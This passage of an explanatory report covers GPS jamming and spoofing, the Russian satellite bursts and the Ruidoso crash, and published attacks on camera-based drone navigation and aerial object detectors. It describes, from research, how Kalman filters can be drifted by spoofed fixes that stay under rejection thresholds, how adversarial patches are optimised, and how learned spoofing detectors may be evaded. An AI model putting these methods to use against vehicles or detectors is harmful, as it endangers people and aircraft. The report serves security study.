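Shipping has the same problem. *Chasing Lightning* (Clements, Kriezis and Humphreys, 2026) describes increasing disruptions at sea and in the air over the past five years. Ships broadcast the position that their satellite receiver computes, so spoofing can make a tracking map show them on land or crowded into one spot. Counting those ships gives the number of affected vessels, but not the number of attacks or of crews who were misled.

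### How aircraft reveal interference

Airliners broadcast their position, usually about twice a second, through a system called ADS-B. They also send codes that describe how reliable that position is. One code gives the estimated accuracy, where a value of 8, for example, means the horizontal error is below 93 metres with 95% probability. Another gives a wider limit that the error should almost never exceed without an alert.

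Jamming makes the satellite signals noisier or leaves the receiver with fewer of them, so the estimated error grows and the aircraft broadcasts a lower code. If one aircraft out of forty does this, its own equipment is the likely cause, but if twenty-five aircraft of different types do it in the same area and recover after leaving, the cause is almost certainly external. Public maps such as GPSJam and Flightradar24 use these codes, though IATA notes that it has not validated their data.

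The method is weaker against spoofing because the codes give only the receiver's own estimate of its error, and a consistent set of counterfeit signals can produce a false position with codes that indicate high accuracy. Analysts then have to look for other signs, such as a reported position that suddenly jumps 50 kilometres or moves in circles that no airliner would fly. The maps also show nothing where no aircraft fly, so closed airspace can appear free of interference.

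They are also a poor guide to conditions on the ground. Lithuania's telecommunications regulator has recorded an increase from three to 36 spoofing antennas along the border with Kaliningrad, Russia's exclave between Poland and Lithuania, according to The Insider's *Scientists name Russian early-warning satellites as a source of GPS interference*. The regulator warns that the interference can reach up to 450 kilometres. That is about the maximum line-of-sight distance between a ground transmitter and an airliner at 12 kilometres, allowing for the slight bending of radio waves in the atmosphere. A car under the same airliner would be far below the transmitter's horizon. Todd Humphreys of the University of Texas told the outlet that ground-based sources affect a radius of no more than 50 kilometres, compared with 450 for a source on an aircraft.

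### The Baltic, the Gulf and stray drones

Armies have defensive reasons to interfere with satellite navigation, since many drones and missiles depend on it. Humphreys accepts that much of Russia's interference is tied to its war with Ukraine. But he argues in the UT Radionavigation Lab's account that interference from Kaliningrad and the Estonian border is more likely offensive, because it originates far from the front and some of the techniques seem designed to disrupt Western aviation. Distance alone is weak evidence now that Ukrainian drones fly so far. The techniques would be stronger evidence, but the account does not describe them.

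IATA reported in February 2026 that the European aviation safety agency's list of areas affected by interference includes, in the Gulf, the airspace of Kuwait, Bahrain and north-western Iran. The following month, IATA's safety release described significant disruption to air traffic from the war between the US and Israel on one side and Iran on the other. This disruption cannot be used to measure interference, because it included rerouting around the fighting that would have been necessary even with perfect GPS. When traffic avoids a region, fewer aircraft are also there to record lost signals.

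Spoofing is one possible reason Ukrainian drones strayed into NATO airspace in 2026. If false signals make a drone's computed position 30 kilometres too far east, its autopilot can correct by steering it 30 kilometres too far west, possibly across a border.

Jamming can have the same result, because inertial navigation drifts without correction and a long-range drone may fly for hours. A drone can also stray because of a fault or a badly planned route. Interference reports from nearby aircraft show that a transmitter was active, but not that the drone's receiver accepted its signals. A surviving flight log would be much better evidence. After jamming, it would show the loss of satellite signals. After spoofing, it might show a sudden jump in position or clock time, or a normal flight along the planned route even though the drone was demonstrably somewhere else.

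Even a log that proved spoofing would not prove that someone had deliberately sent the drone to a NATO country. Precise steering is difficult, and signals meant only to protect a port or city can push a passing drone in an unintended direction.

### Short bursts from space

Most interference comes from transmitters on or near the ground, but *Chasing Lightning* is about interference from space. In late 2024, a British researcher noticed that GPS reception had repeatedly weakened across northern Europe for less than ten seconds at a time. The researcher contacted Dana Goward, who had just published an article on the danger of jamming from space, and Goward put the researcher in touch with Humphreys. Goward describes these events in a SpaceNews opinion piece, *Russia is jamming GPS from space* (2026). A project for the European Space Agency had briefly mentioned the phenomenon in 2023.

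Clements and colleagues analysed data from 165 ground stations, recorded once a second from January 2019 to April 2026. The stations stand at known places and measure the signal-to-noise ratio of every satellite they track, in decibels. A drop of 5 decibels cuts the ratio to about a third, and a drop of 10 cuts it to a tenth. To find short bursts, the team compared each reading with those a few seconds before and after:

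drop = (earlier reading + later reading) ÷ 2 − current reading

If the readings are 45, 39 and 45, the drop is 6 decibels. Slow changes, such as a satellite sinking towards the horizon, largely cancel out. The team then averaged the result over all the satellites a station was tracking.

They set the alarm so that ordinary noise would trigger it once in 10,000 readings. At one reading per second, each station would still raise about nine false alarms a day, and local interference would add more. The team therefore looked for alarms that went off at the same moment at distant stations. On 9 June 2021, 58 stations detected the same burst, including some in Finland, Italy and Greenland. The signal-to-noise ratio fell by up to 6 decibels, with the largest drops around the Baltic.

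On 75 days, at least one burst caused a drop of 5 decibels or more somewhere. The number of bursts is higher because some days had many. Another 47 days had only weaker bursts. The largest drop, 10 decibels, occurred in Poland in 2025. The yearly totals for the 75 days show no clear trend: 8 in 2019 (all from October on), 17 in 2020, 5 in 2021, 7 in 2022, 15 in 2023, 9 in 2024, 12 in 2025 and 2 in early 2026. The bursts have caused no major disruption, according to UT Radionavigation Lab's *Russian Satellites Caught Jamming GPS in Europe* (2026).

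The sun can also weaken reception over a whole continent. During a strong solar flare in November 2025, reception dropped on all GPS frequencies at stations across the sunlit side of the Earth, in South Africa for hundreds of seconds. The mysterious bursts, by contrast, began within a second, affected only frequencies in and near the main civil band, and did not reach the rest of the world.

### Tracing the source

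The source of the burst of 9 June 2021 must have been above the horizon at all 58 stations at once. The lowest point that meets this condition is 1,212 kilometres up, which rules out any aircraft. The condition left 201 catalogued satellites as candidates. Signal strength alone could not reliably narrow the list to one, because the transmitter's power and direction were unknown.

A recording from 11 February 2026 made the difference. Receivers in Amsterdam and Trondheim captured the same 2.3 seconds of a burst as raw radio signal. By shifting one recording against the other until they matched, the team found how much later the signal reached one city. This delay reveals how much farther away the source was:

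difference in distance = speed of light × difference in arrival time

One such difference confines the source to a curved surface in space. But a satellite moves, so the difference changes in a way that depends on its orbit. The team measured it 40 times in two seconds and compared the results with the predicted values for every catalogued satellite above the horizon. Only the Russian early-warning satellite Cosmos 2546 fitted. After a constant correction for errors in its catalogued orbit, the measurements scattered around the predicted values by 1.2 metres.

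The main weakness is that this orbit was 40 hours old. The team assumed an error of 10 kilometres in each direction, but could raise this to 500 kilometres before a second satellite also fitted. They also tested the timing method on GPS satellites, whose positions are known precisely, and the measured and predicted differences agreed to within 15 nanoseconds, equivalent to 4.5 metres. A Starlink satellite also matched the pattern of the burst, but it was over the Pacific, far below the European horizon.

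Cosmos 2546 cannot have caused all the bursts, because they began in 2019 and Russia launched it in May 2020. It belongs to EKS, a group of six satellites that watch for missile launches. On all 75 days, at least one EKS satellite was high in the sky over every affected station. This is weaker evidence than the recording, because the satellites' orbits keep them over the far north most of the time. But SoylentNews' *Mystery of GPS interference across Europe raises questions about Russian motives* (2026), a repost of an Ars Technica article, reports that the Spanish company GMV independently traced bursts to at least two of the satellites. The Insider, citing the New York Times, reports that three have been firmly identified in all.

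### Did Russia mean to interfere?

*Chasing Lightning* leaves open whether the interference was deliberate and discusses the consequences only "if deliberate". Humphreys went further in public. SpaceNews quotes him as saying that the data show "it has to be intentional". He was more careful with the YouTube channel Veritasium, saying that he could no longer confidently call it accidental.

The timing of the bursts is the best argument against a malfunction. They came mostly during working hours on working days, especially from Tuesday to Thursday, and a faulty transmitter would not follow the working week. On 15 of the 75 days, a burst near the main GPS frequency was followed by one in a band of China's BeiDou, and the two never overlapped, which looks like a controlled sequence. Clements and colleagues found that strong bursts on the same day were often spaced by multiples of 150 seconds,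 which casts doubt on Goward's additional argument that the bursts are irregular, unlike an equipment fault.

All this suggests that someone switched on the transmitter on purpose, though not necessarily to cause interference. Richard Bowden of GMV considers the signals intentional "without a doubt" but thinks they may be short messages. Jalopnik's *Russia Might Have Space-Based GPS Jamming Capabilities*, citing the New York Times, reports that Pavel Podvig, an expert on Russia's nuclear forces, doubts that Russia would give early-warning satellites a second mission. These satellites help Russia detect a nuclear attack, so using them as jammers would invite an opponent to treat them as targets.

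The signal near the GPS band is slightly off the band's centre, and Humphreys suspects that Russia may be testing the transmitter there so that it can move the signal onto the centre in a war. Victoria Samson of the Secure World Foundation also believes it looks like a jammer. In Defense One's *Mystery GPS outages traced to Russian satellite* (2026), she suggests that Russia used this group because it is in the right position over Europe and because Moscow did not expect anyone to notice.

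The recorded signal could be jamming or a message. It repeated itself for the first 0.3 seconds, and much of the repetition continued afterwards. This fits a jammer better than a message, because repetition carries no new information, but messages often begin with a repeating pattern so that the receiver can synchronise. Decoding a message in the later part would support Bowden, and a wartime burst in the centre of the GPS band would support Humphreys.

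### Why aircraft can stay wrong after leaving

An airliner's systems may not recover at once when it leaves a spoofed area, even though it is receiving genuine signals again. In a sample of about 370,000 flights, IATA found that receivers exposed to interference took more than 30 minutes to recover in a significant number of cases. An airliner flying at 900 kilometres an hour covers 450 kilometres in 30 minutes.

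False data can remain in several places after interference ends, including the receiver's memory. A receiver stores its last position, the time and the satellites' orbits, and uses them to predict which satellites it should find and where. If the stored data are false, it searches for the wrong signals or rejects the right ones as implausible. Some receivers need a restart, which crews cannot always perform in flight.

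False fixes can also leave the inertial system with a wrong estimate of speed or of sensor error. An error of 2 metres per second in the estimated speed moves the computed position another 3.6 kilometres from the truth in half an hour, even with no spoofer in range.

Other aircraft equipment takes its position or time from the same source. A terrain warning system compares the aircraft's position with a stored map of the ground. Given a false position, it may sound a pull-up warning over flat land or fail to warn of a mountain ahead. The text link with air traffic control relies on GPS time and can fail when the clock is wrong. The effects depend on the receiver model and how the manufacturer connected it to the rest of the aircraft, so interference can affect two airliners on the same route differently.

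Interference has mostly taken up airlines' time and attention, because crews can still navigate by ground-based radio beacons, by inertial systems that have rejected the false satellite positions, or by headings from a controller. IATA describes heavier workloads, rerouted flights and diversions. The most common types of accident in 2025 were tail strikes, landing gear problems, runway excursions and damage on the ground.

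### The crash near Ruidoso

IATA's accident statistics leave out small aircraft such as the Beech C90 air ambulance that crashed near Ruidoso, New Mexico, on 14 May 2026, killing both pilots and both flight nurses. The US military was jamming GPS in the area at the time. The case involves jamming, not spoofing, but the two may be connected. Humphreys explains in the UT Radionavigation Lab's *NTSB Investigates GPS Jamming in New Mexico Plane Crash* (2026) that the Army surrounds some spoofing tests at the nearby White Sands range with powerful jammers so that the false signals cannot mislead civilian aircraft.

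According to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB)'s *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report* (2026), the aircraft left Roswell at about 23:52 on a moonless night to collect a patient. Shortly after midnight, the controller told the crew that they were 1,000 feet too high. They answered that they had lost GPS and needed a heading. Three other aircraft reported the same loss. The crew first asked for a satellite-based approach, then for one that follows a radio beam from the ground, and the controller directed them north to line up for it.

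At about 00:05, air traffic control asked the military to stop jamming. When the jamming stopped, the aircraft's recorded ADS-B positions, which had dropped from one every two or three seconds to about one a minute, returned to their normal rate. At 00:08, the crew reported Ruidoso in sight from about 31 miles away and offered to continue visually, and the controller cleared them to do so. Two minutes later, air traffic control told the military that it could resume jamming, and the positions became less frequent again. The Capitan Mountains lay between the aircraft and the airport. At about 00:15, the aircraft hit them at 9,950 feet (3,033 metres), some 230 feet below a radio station near the summit.

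The NTSB has established that the jamming was active, that the crew lost GPS and that the jamming had resumed before the impact, but it has not named a cause of the crash. Its final report should follow in 2027, according to WTOP News' *Military jamming disrupted a medical plane's GPS system before it crashed* (2026). UT Radionavigation Lab writes that the NTSB found jamming to be a factor, but the preliminary report contains no such finding. The Department of the Interior's *GPS Interference Testing* (2026) states only that jamming may have contributed to the crew's loss of navigation capability, not that it caused the crash.

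There are also good reasons to look for other causes. The crew's briefing included a warning that GPS might be unavailable within 240 nautical miles (444 kilometres) at 10,000 feet. Once the pilots accepted a visual approach, they were responsible for avoiding the terrain. John Cox, a retired airline pilot, told the Associated Press that losing GPS should not result in the loss of an airplane.

The alternative to GPS was not straightforward, because the airport's automatic weather broadcast was out of service and the charts for both instrument approaches forbid their use without a local air pressure setting for the altimeter. It is unclear from the preliminary report whether the crew could have obtained the setting another way, or whether this influenced their decision to continue visually. The report does not mention a terrain warning system. If the aircraft had one that depended on GPS,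 the renewed jamming could have disabled it during the last five minutes, when the pilots were descending towards an unlit mountain. A separate tracking device on board recorded GPS positions throughout the flight, so not every receiver on the aircraft failed.

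## Can navigation by AI and cameras be misled too?

When satellite signals are unreliable, a drone can navigate using camera images of the ground. Its software compares each image with either the previous one or a stored map, and the two methods fail in different ways.

### Measuring motion and matching maps

Visual odometry works out how far the drone has moved from how far the ground has shifted between two frames. For a camera pointing straight down,

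distance moved = height × shift in the image ÷ focal length

with the shift and the focal length both in pixels. At a height of 100 metres and a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a shift of 20 pixels means that the drone has moved 2 metres. The software adds up these steps, including their errors. If its estimate of the height is 1% too large, every step comes out 1% too long, and after 100 kilometres the computed position is 1 kilometre off. Random errors partly cancel, but a consistent one keeps growing.

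Map matching locates a drone by comparing its camera image with satellite images whose coordinates are known. *A Deep Learning Framework with Geographic Information Adaptive Loss* (2025) describes the usual method, in which a neural network extracts features from the drone's image and finds the satellite image with the most similar features. The coordinates of that satellite image give the drone's position. The network has to recognise the same place in a slanted view from low altitude and a vertical view from space.

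Errors in map matching don't add up over the flight, but a single one can be large, for example if two villages look alike. *Beyond Matching to Tiles* (2026) reports that the drone's view rarely lines up with one stored tile, and that accuracy suffers when it doesn't or when the ground has few distinctive features. The paper's network calculates the position directly instead of picking a tile, but the paper still describes reliable matching under these conditions as an open question.

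The two methods work well together because odometry narrows down where to search the map, and a match removes the drift that odometry has accumulated. But if the drift is already larger than the search area, the search misses the correct tile.

### How a filter weighs its sensors

Most navigation software combines its sensors with a Kalman filter. The filter predicts the next position from the inertial sensors, then moves the prediction part of the way towards each new measurement. For a single coordinate, it calculates

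K = P ÷ (P + R)

new position = predicted position + K × (measured position − predicted position)

where P is the square of the prediction's uncertainty and R the square of the measurement's. If the prediction is uncertain by 3 metres and a satellite fix by 4, K is 9 ÷ 25, or 0.36, so the filter moves 36% of the way towards the fix.

Before doing so, it usually checks whether the measurement is plausible. A common test rejects any measurement for which

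(measured position − predicted position)² ÷ (P + R) > 3.84

In the example, the limit is 9.8 metres. The filter rejects a fix that jumps 200 metres, but accepts one that is 5 metres from the predicted position and moves its estimate 1.8 metres towards it. The next prediction starts from the shifted estimate, so the false fix can move another 1.8 metres and still be 5 metres away. At one fix per second and with a constant K, the position drifts by 108 metres a minute without any fix failing the test.

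Genuine camera fixes would pull the estimate back, but over fog or open water there may be none, and the prediction becomes less certain. If its uncertainty grows to 20 metres, K rises to 0.96 and the limit rises to 40 metres. The filter is therefore easiest to mislead when it has gone longest without a good fix from another sensor.

In *Drift with Devil*, Shen, Won and colleagues (2020) found this weakness in the navigation software of Baidu's Apollo self-driving cars. Apollo combines GPS and inertial sensors with a laser scanner. It matches the laser scans to a stored map, much as a drone matches camera images. In a first analysis, the team added the most damaging GPS errors they could find to a recorded drive. 71% of the attacks shifted the computed position by less than 50 centimetres, too little to take a car off the road. But a few caused shifts of more than 2 metres that grew exponentially,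 until the filter followed the false GPS and rejected the correct laser position as an outlier.

These takeovers happened only while the filter was unusually uncertain, so the team designed an attack that probes for such moments and then increases the error quickly. Given two minutes and the best settings for each of six recordings, the attack produced an error large enough to send the car off the road at least 97% of the time. With settings chosen in advance, the average success rate was 84.2%. The team ran these tests in software and assumed that the attacker could follow the car and track its position precisely.

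A drone that has learned to steer by trial and error can have a similar weakness. *GPS Spoofing Attacks on AI-based Navigation Systems with Obstacle Avoidance in UAV* (2025) found that false GPS positions could mislead the learned navigation system even when they stayed within what the autopilot's spoofing detector tolerates.

### Moving patterns and false landmarks

Attackers can also target the camera. Davidson, Wu and colleagues (2016), in *Controlling UAVs with Sensor Input Spoofing Attacks*, misled two consumer drones that hold their position by tracking the ground with a camera. *Security and Privacy in the Emerging Cyber-Physical World* (2021) explains that the attacker projects a pattern of light onto the ground and moves it. If the pattern slides east, the drone appears to be drifting west, so the controller flies it east to compensate. As a defence, Davidson and colleagues proposed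 an algorithm that looks for the motion that most image features share and ignores the rest. This should help as long as the false features are in the minority.

Printed patterns can also mislead camera-based navigation. *Kidnapping Deep Learning-based Multirotors using Optimized Flying Adversarial Patches* (2023) describes an experiment by Nemcovsky and colleagues, who placed adversarial patches at fixed points in a simulated and a real scene. In both, the patches badly distorted a visual odometry system's estimate of how far it had travelled.

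The errors can be very large when the pattern fills much of the view. Ebine, Nomoto and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the End-to-End Impact of False Localization Attacks on vSLAM-Based Autonomous Drones*, tested ORB-SLAM3, a widely used program that tracks a camera's motion while building a map of its surroundings. They projected a moving pattern for 30 seconds onto a screen about a metre in front of a stationary camera. The program calculated that the camera had moved by up to 252 metres. An accelerometer would have revealed the error, because a camera cannot cover that distance from a standstill without accelerating.

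The team then tested a whole closed-loop flight, in which the drone acted on its own false position, but only in simulation. The drone's route ran through a warehouse, 3 metres above the floor, towards a 9-by-12-metre screen. The pattern made the drone appear to climb, so the controller steered it down by about 70 metres. A real drone would have hit the floor almost at once. Ebine and colleagues consider the attack unlikely to work outdoors, where ORB-SLAM3 is too inaccurate for drones to rely on.

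*Adversarial Attacks and Detection in Visual Place Recognition for Safer Robot Navigation* (2025) studied a task closely related to navigating by stored maps, in which a robot recognises a place by comparing its camera image with earlier ones. The paper applied several attacks, including the pixel-by-pixel method of Goodfellow and colleagues. It also proposed a detector that switches the robot to a safer way of navigating when an attack seems likely. Changing pixels is a digital attack, so it requires access to the image file.

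### Obstacles that aren't there

Many drones avoid obstacles with a stereo camera, which has two lenses side by side. A nearby object appears at different places in the two images, and the software calculates

depth = focal length × distance between lenses ÷ difference in position

If a stereo camera has a focal length of 700 pixels and lenses 12 centimetres apart, the position of an object 7 metres away shifts by 12 pixels between the two images, and that of an object half a metre away shifts by 168. The software has to decide which points in the two images match. If it pairs points that don't match, it calculates a depth for an object that doesn't exist.

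In *DoubleStar*, Zhou, Yan and colleagues (2021) caused such false pairs with two light sources. Each source looked brighter in one of the two images, and the software matched them as a single object. Reflections inside the lenses produced further false matches. The attack needed no knowledge of the software and no access to the camera's images.

In an outdoor flight test, the team stopped a DJI consumer drone from 7 metres away in daylight. Its obstacle avoidance overrode the pilot, who was still pushing the throttle forward. In another flight, they made the drone drift off course while it was following a person, but they demonstrated precise steering only in simulation. They could create false depths from up to 15 metres away at night and 8 metres by day. Using brighter light by day eventually stopped extending the range, partly because the camera adjusted its exposure.

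Attacks without a light source have so far been tested in conditions closer to those of a laboratory. *DepthVanish* (2025) used printed patches to disrupt stereo depth estimates. The patches caused smaller errors in physical tests than in digital ones, but they also affected a commercial depth camera. *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* (2026) showed that contaminating the cover of one lens can distort the combined depth even if the other lens is clean. The attacker has to reach the drone before take-off to do this. In software tests on driving images, two of the defences left roughly 30–45% of the depth error in daytime scenes.

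### Sound and radio interference with motion sensors

Sound can disrupt inertial sensors, which were supposed to be beyond an outsider's reach. A small gyroscope contains a vibrating mass, and sound at the right pitch can make it resonate and give false readings of rotation. In *Rocking Drones with Intentional Sound Noise on Gyroscopic Sensors*, Son, Shin and colleagues found that 7 of 15 gyroscope models were vulnerable. They then tested two drones in flight, each with a speaker attached 10 centimetres from the gyroscope. One drone fell in all 20 trials. The other kept flying because the sound disturbed only its measurement of heading, which a magnetometer also provided.

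Range is the main limitation. Son and colleagues calculated that their speaker would work from about 17 centimetres away and a far more powerful acoustic device might reach 37 metres, but they didn't test this. Simple barriers also weakened the effect considerably. *Un-Rocking Drones* (Jeong, Kim and colleagues, 2023) lists shielding among several defences that need hardware changes.

Electromagnetic interference can bypass the sensor. In *Paralyzing Drones via EMI Signal Injection on Sensory Communication Channels*, Jang, Cho and colleagues (2023) corrupted the data travelling between a drone's motion sensors and its flight controller, whose circuit board acted as an unintended antenna. In a shielded chamber, they crashed hovering drones from several metres away. They also tried to test DJI and Pixhawk drones, but the chamber blocked GPS. The Pixhawk drone could not hover without GPS, and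 the DJI drone needed more height than was safe, according to the team's page *Restrictions on EMI attacks on commercial drones*.

Crashing a drone is much easier than steering it. In *Blind Spot in Sensor Fusion*, Han and Kim looked for a way to steer drones that run PX4 or ArduPilot, the two main open-source autopilots. Both autopilots use gyroscope readings immediately to keep the drone level, but correct errors in those readings much more slowly. If a false reading shows a slow roll to the right, the controller rolls the drone left until the reading returns to zero. The drone is then tilted and accelerating sideways, while its software estimates that it is level.

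Only the gyroscope measures rotation directly, so the filter can detect a gyroscope error only once GPS shows the drone drifting away. In a simulation with genuine GPS signals, the filter took 2.5 seconds to start correcting a false gyroscope reading, compared with 0.14 seconds for an accelerometer error that initially had the same effect. On average, the gyroscope error pushed the drone 404 metres off position, while the accelerometer error pushed it 2.2 metres.

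Han and Kim trained a program to keep changing the false readings so that the filter never caught up. It steered simulated drones to within 10 metres of a target in 85.1% of 1,200 attempts, and it succeeded in all seven real flights, where the target was about 52 metres away. But in those flights the false readings reached the autopilot over a telemetry link, and the program used data from the drone's own sensors. A real attacker would have to inject the readings by sound or laser while tracking the drone from outside, so Han and Kim describe their result as an upper limit on how well a drone can be steered.

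### Detectors that learn to recognise spoofing

Machine learning can also help defend against false signals. Unlike the fixed checks inside a GPS receiver, a learned detector learns the signs of spoofing from examples. Its input can be measurements of the signal or data about the flight. The detector in *Learning-based Detection of GPS Spoofing Attack for Quadrotors* (2025) uses the differences between the sensor readings and the predictions of a model of the drone.

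That detector beat older methods on most measures. In the same tests, results could vary with the type of attack. A support vector machine, one of the older learning methods, scored 0.85 out of 1 against one attack and 0.72 against another on the same model of drone.

Realistic training data are hard to get because few places allow anyone to broadcast false GPS signals. *GPS-IDS* (2024), a detector for self-driving cars, was tested partly on simulated data. According to *GNSS/GPS Spoofing and Jamming Identification Using Machine Learning and Deep Learning* (2025), most research focuses on the choice of model and gives too little attention to how the data affect the result. A detector can score well on simulated attacks by learning quirks of the simulator that live signals don't have.

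Even a detector with a high accuracy figure can raise frequent false alarms. One that checks the signal once a second and wrongly raises the alarm in 1% of checks produces 36 false alarms an hour. If the drone abandons GPS after each one, the false alarms have some of the same effect as jamming. Requiring several alarms in a row before the drone reacts reduces the number of false responses, but gives a real attack more time.

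A careful attacker will also avoid the signs a detector checks for. *Real-Time Bayesian Detection of Drift-Evasive GNSS Spoofing* (2025) addresses false positions that drift too slowly for conventional detectors to catch. Its method monitors a drone that has learned to choose its own manoeuvres, checking for abrupt changes in the values the drone's network assigns to possible actions. The paper reports that this reveals slow attacks early. An attacker who knew about the method might look for a drift that keeps those values steady, so it would be harder to detect attackers who adapt to it.

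Han and Kim's work gives an idea of how large the gap can be, although it concerns gyroscopes and a detector based on the physics of flight, not a learned GPS detector. In simulation, the detector flagged only 5 of 21 successful attacks. It missed the rest because the false readings were small enough to stay within its limits, even though the attack program had not been trained to evade it.

*Electronic Warfare Cyberattacks, Countermeasures and Modern Defensive Strategies of UAV Avionics* (2025) suggests using a drone's camera as an independent check on its GPS coordinates. If GPS places the drone over a town and the camera shows forest, one of them is wrong. A spoofer would have to falsify both so that they agree, but the check is of little use over water or unbroken snow.

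### Is a drone without a radio link immune?

Ukraine already flies drones that navigate by camera. Mediafax, a Romanian news agency summarising a report in The Telegraph, describes AI-controlled systems that recognise terrain and attack targets almost 500 kilometres from their operators, without sending any signal that Russia could jam or spoof. The claim is sound as far as radio is concerned, because a drone that uses neither satellites nor a control link doesn't rely on any radio signal that a jammer could block.

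The published attacks on cameras and motion sensors don't refute that claim, because they worked over distances of centimetres to about 15 metres. A misleading pattern on the ground would be hard to scale up, according to a rough calculation. From 200 metres up, a camera with a 60-degree field of view covers a square about 230 metres across. In Ebine and colleagues' simulation, the effect weakened once the pattern filled less than about half the view. To fill half of this square, a pattern would have to cover 2.7 hectares, almost four football pitches, and a drone flying at 30 metres per second would cross the whole square in about eight seconds.

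But a drone can lose its way even without a carefully designed pattern. Fog, darkness or fresh snow can make the ground unrecognisable, and the war changes the landscape shown in the stored images. The error in the drone's estimated position grows until it finds a match again.

A drone that navigates by camera can still be vulnerable to radio attacks if it carries a satellite receiver, even as a backup. Ramsey Faragher, who heads the Royal Institute of Navigation, told the newspaper that Russia also broadcasts false times, sometimes decades off, which can crash a drone's software. A drone like the Hornet, which carries both a camera and a receiver, is protected from such attacks only if its software can ignore the receiver completely.

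The same article blames Russian interference for the Ukrainian drones that strayed into NATO countries. If that is right, at least some long-range drones still depend on satellites. Strikes at 500 kilometres show that navigation by camera can work at that range. To judge how reliably it works, we would also need to know how many drones set out and why the others did not arrive.

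## Can AI that reads satellite and aerial images be fooled?

Satellites and drones take far more pictures than people can examine, so neural networks increasingly do the first search for vehicles, aircraft and ships. A printed pattern can hide a car from such a network, at least when the network, the scene and the car's size in the image match those the pattern was designed for. In a desert test where the match was poor, printed patterns had no visible effect.

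### How a program finds the pattern

An adversarial patch changes only a small part of the image, but it can change that part as strongly as a printer allows, so a camera may be able to record it. To design one, an attacker needs a detector and a set of aerial images that contain the target. A program pastes a random pattern onto the targets, runs the detector, and calculates how a slight change to each pixel of the pattern would affect the detector's scores. It then adjusts the pattern to lower the scores and repeats the process with the new pattern, keeping the detector's weights fixed.

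A pattern that works from only one angle is of little use, so the program also varies how it pastes the pattern. It looks for the pattern P with the lowest value of

average of S(x, P, t) + a × U(P) + b × R(P)

The average runs over many images x and many random changes t to the pattern's angle, size and lighting. S is the detector's score for the target. U measures how far the pattern's colours are from those a printer can produce, and R measures how much neighbouring pixels differ. The numbers a and b set how much these two penalties count.

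Suppose one pattern cuts the score to 0.1 at one angle but leaves it at 0.8 at ten others, while another cuts it to 0.4 at all eleven. The average scores are 0.74 and 0.4, so the program chooses the second pattern, which works moderately well at every angle. But the program tunes the pattern only for the changes it tries. If it varies the size by a factor of two, the pattern may not work at a tenth of the size.

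Printing weakens an adversarial pattern because ink cannot match every colour on a screen, and sunlight, shade and glare change the colours further. Distance also weakens it because each camera pixel averages the colours in the area it covers, which removes fine detail. This is why abrupt changes in the pattern are penalised during design. *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (Woo and Lee, 2026) tested this penalty in software. Without it, the pattern lowered a car detector's scores by 33% on average. A moderate penalty increased the reduction to about 80%, but the heaviest one tested achieved only 47% because it made the pattern almost a single colour.

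### Cars in a street and a car park

Du, Chen and colleagues (2021) ran one of the first outdoor tests of physical attacks on aerial image recognition, described in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*. They filmed a side street from the tenth floor of a building, 40 metres up, and a car park from a drone at 60 metres. They attacked YOLOv3, a widely used detector that they had trained further on overhead images of cars. The attack was white-box, meaning that they designed it with full access to the detector's internal workings.

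The team put a paper print of 119 by 84 centimetres on the roofs of three cars. They measured

score ratio = average score with the print ÷ average score without it

In the street, the ratios for roof prints ranged from 0.197 to 0.343, so scores fell by about two thirds to four fifths. The ratios varied more in the car park, where they were 0.208 for a blue car, 0.509 for a grey one and 0.746 for a white one. A car that scores 0.9 without a print would score about 0.19 at the lowest car park ratio and 0.67 at the highest. A detector that reports everything above 0.5 would miss the car at the lower score and still find it at the higher one.

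Du and colleagues also laid printed strips on the ground around a parked car, so that a driver could park between them. In software, the strips lowered the scores in the street by 81% on average, compared with 71% for the roof patterns. They did worse outdoors, with ratios of 0.429 and 0.748. The strips only work if the car is parked in the right spot, whereas a roof print moves with the car.

The attacker had considerable advantages in this test. The team designed each pattern on several hundred images of the same street or car park where they later tested it. An army hiding its own vehicles could do the same by photographing its own base from above, but it would rarely have a copy of the enemy's detector. Part of the measured drop may also have come simply from covering the roof, rather than from the particular pattern. In software, random patterns on the roof lowered the scores by 29%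 in the street and 51% in the car park, and the team did not film random prints outdoors for comparison.

Woo and Lee's paper adds no independent outdoor evidence. It describes filming a field test, but its table of outdoor results cites Du and colleagues, and all the numbers in it match theirs, as do the frame totals. The new material is in software, where Woo and Lee also tried strips on only two sides of the car and reported a second measure, average precision, which combines how many of the real cars a detector finds with how many of its detections are correct.

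| Pattern, in software | Average drop in score | Average precision |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 56.2% |
| On the roof | 72.6% | 6.0% |
| Around the car | 85.5% | 7.5% |
| On two sides | 67.4% | 10.9% |
| Random, on the roof | 29.1% | 20.0% |

Woo and Lee conclude that strips around the car work best in software and roof prints work best outdoors. By average precision, however, the roof pattern was slightly better in software too. They also report that adding simulated rain, fog and snow while designing the pattern made it less effective, which is true when measured by the drop in score. But the patterns designed for bad weather reduced the detector's average precision more, in all three positions and whether or not the test images included weather. Average precision is the more useful guide for someone trying to hide a car, because a large drop in score achieves nothing if the score stays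 above the threshold.

### A Jeep in the desert

The result that casts the most doubt on patch attacks comes from the research organisation RAND. Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models*, hired a drone photographer to follow a Jeep around a property in Kern County, California. The drone recorded 22 videos, mostly from 400 feet (122 metres). The team fixed printed patches to the Jeep, the largest about 1.2 metres square, and laid others on the ground along its route.

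The team tested four detectors, all versions of a design called Faster R-CNN. One had been trained only on everyday photographs. The other three had been trained further on satellite images and on pictures from aircraft and a low-flying drone. The team didn't specialise any of them for the desert site, partly because of limited resources and partly because it expected many real users to rely on lightly adapted models in unfamiliar places.

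The patterns had a different purpose from those of Du and colleagues. The program designed them to increase every kind of detector error. In practice, they produced a cluster of false detections on the patch and sometimes drew detections away from real objects nearby. This worked in software. For the detector trained on low-flying drone images, the larger pattern cut average precision from 0.71 to 0.02, while a random pattern of the same size left it at 0.71. But the share of real vehicles the detector found fell only from 0.77 to 0.73, so most of the drop in average precision came from false detections rather than missed vehicles.

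Outdoors, Hartnett and colleagues found no frame in which a print worked as intended. The prints produced no false detections, and the detectors still detected the Jeep, though they sometimes mislabeled it.

The team then checked their procedure for mistakes. Close-up phone photographs of the prints produced false detections, so the printing had not ruined the patterns. Digitally pasting a pattern into a desert image also worked, so the desert scenery was not the cause. The main remaining explanation was the change of size. In a further software test, shrinking a pattern to 89.5% of its size, or resizing the image around it by a similar amount, was enough to remove the effect.

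### Why the two field tests disagree

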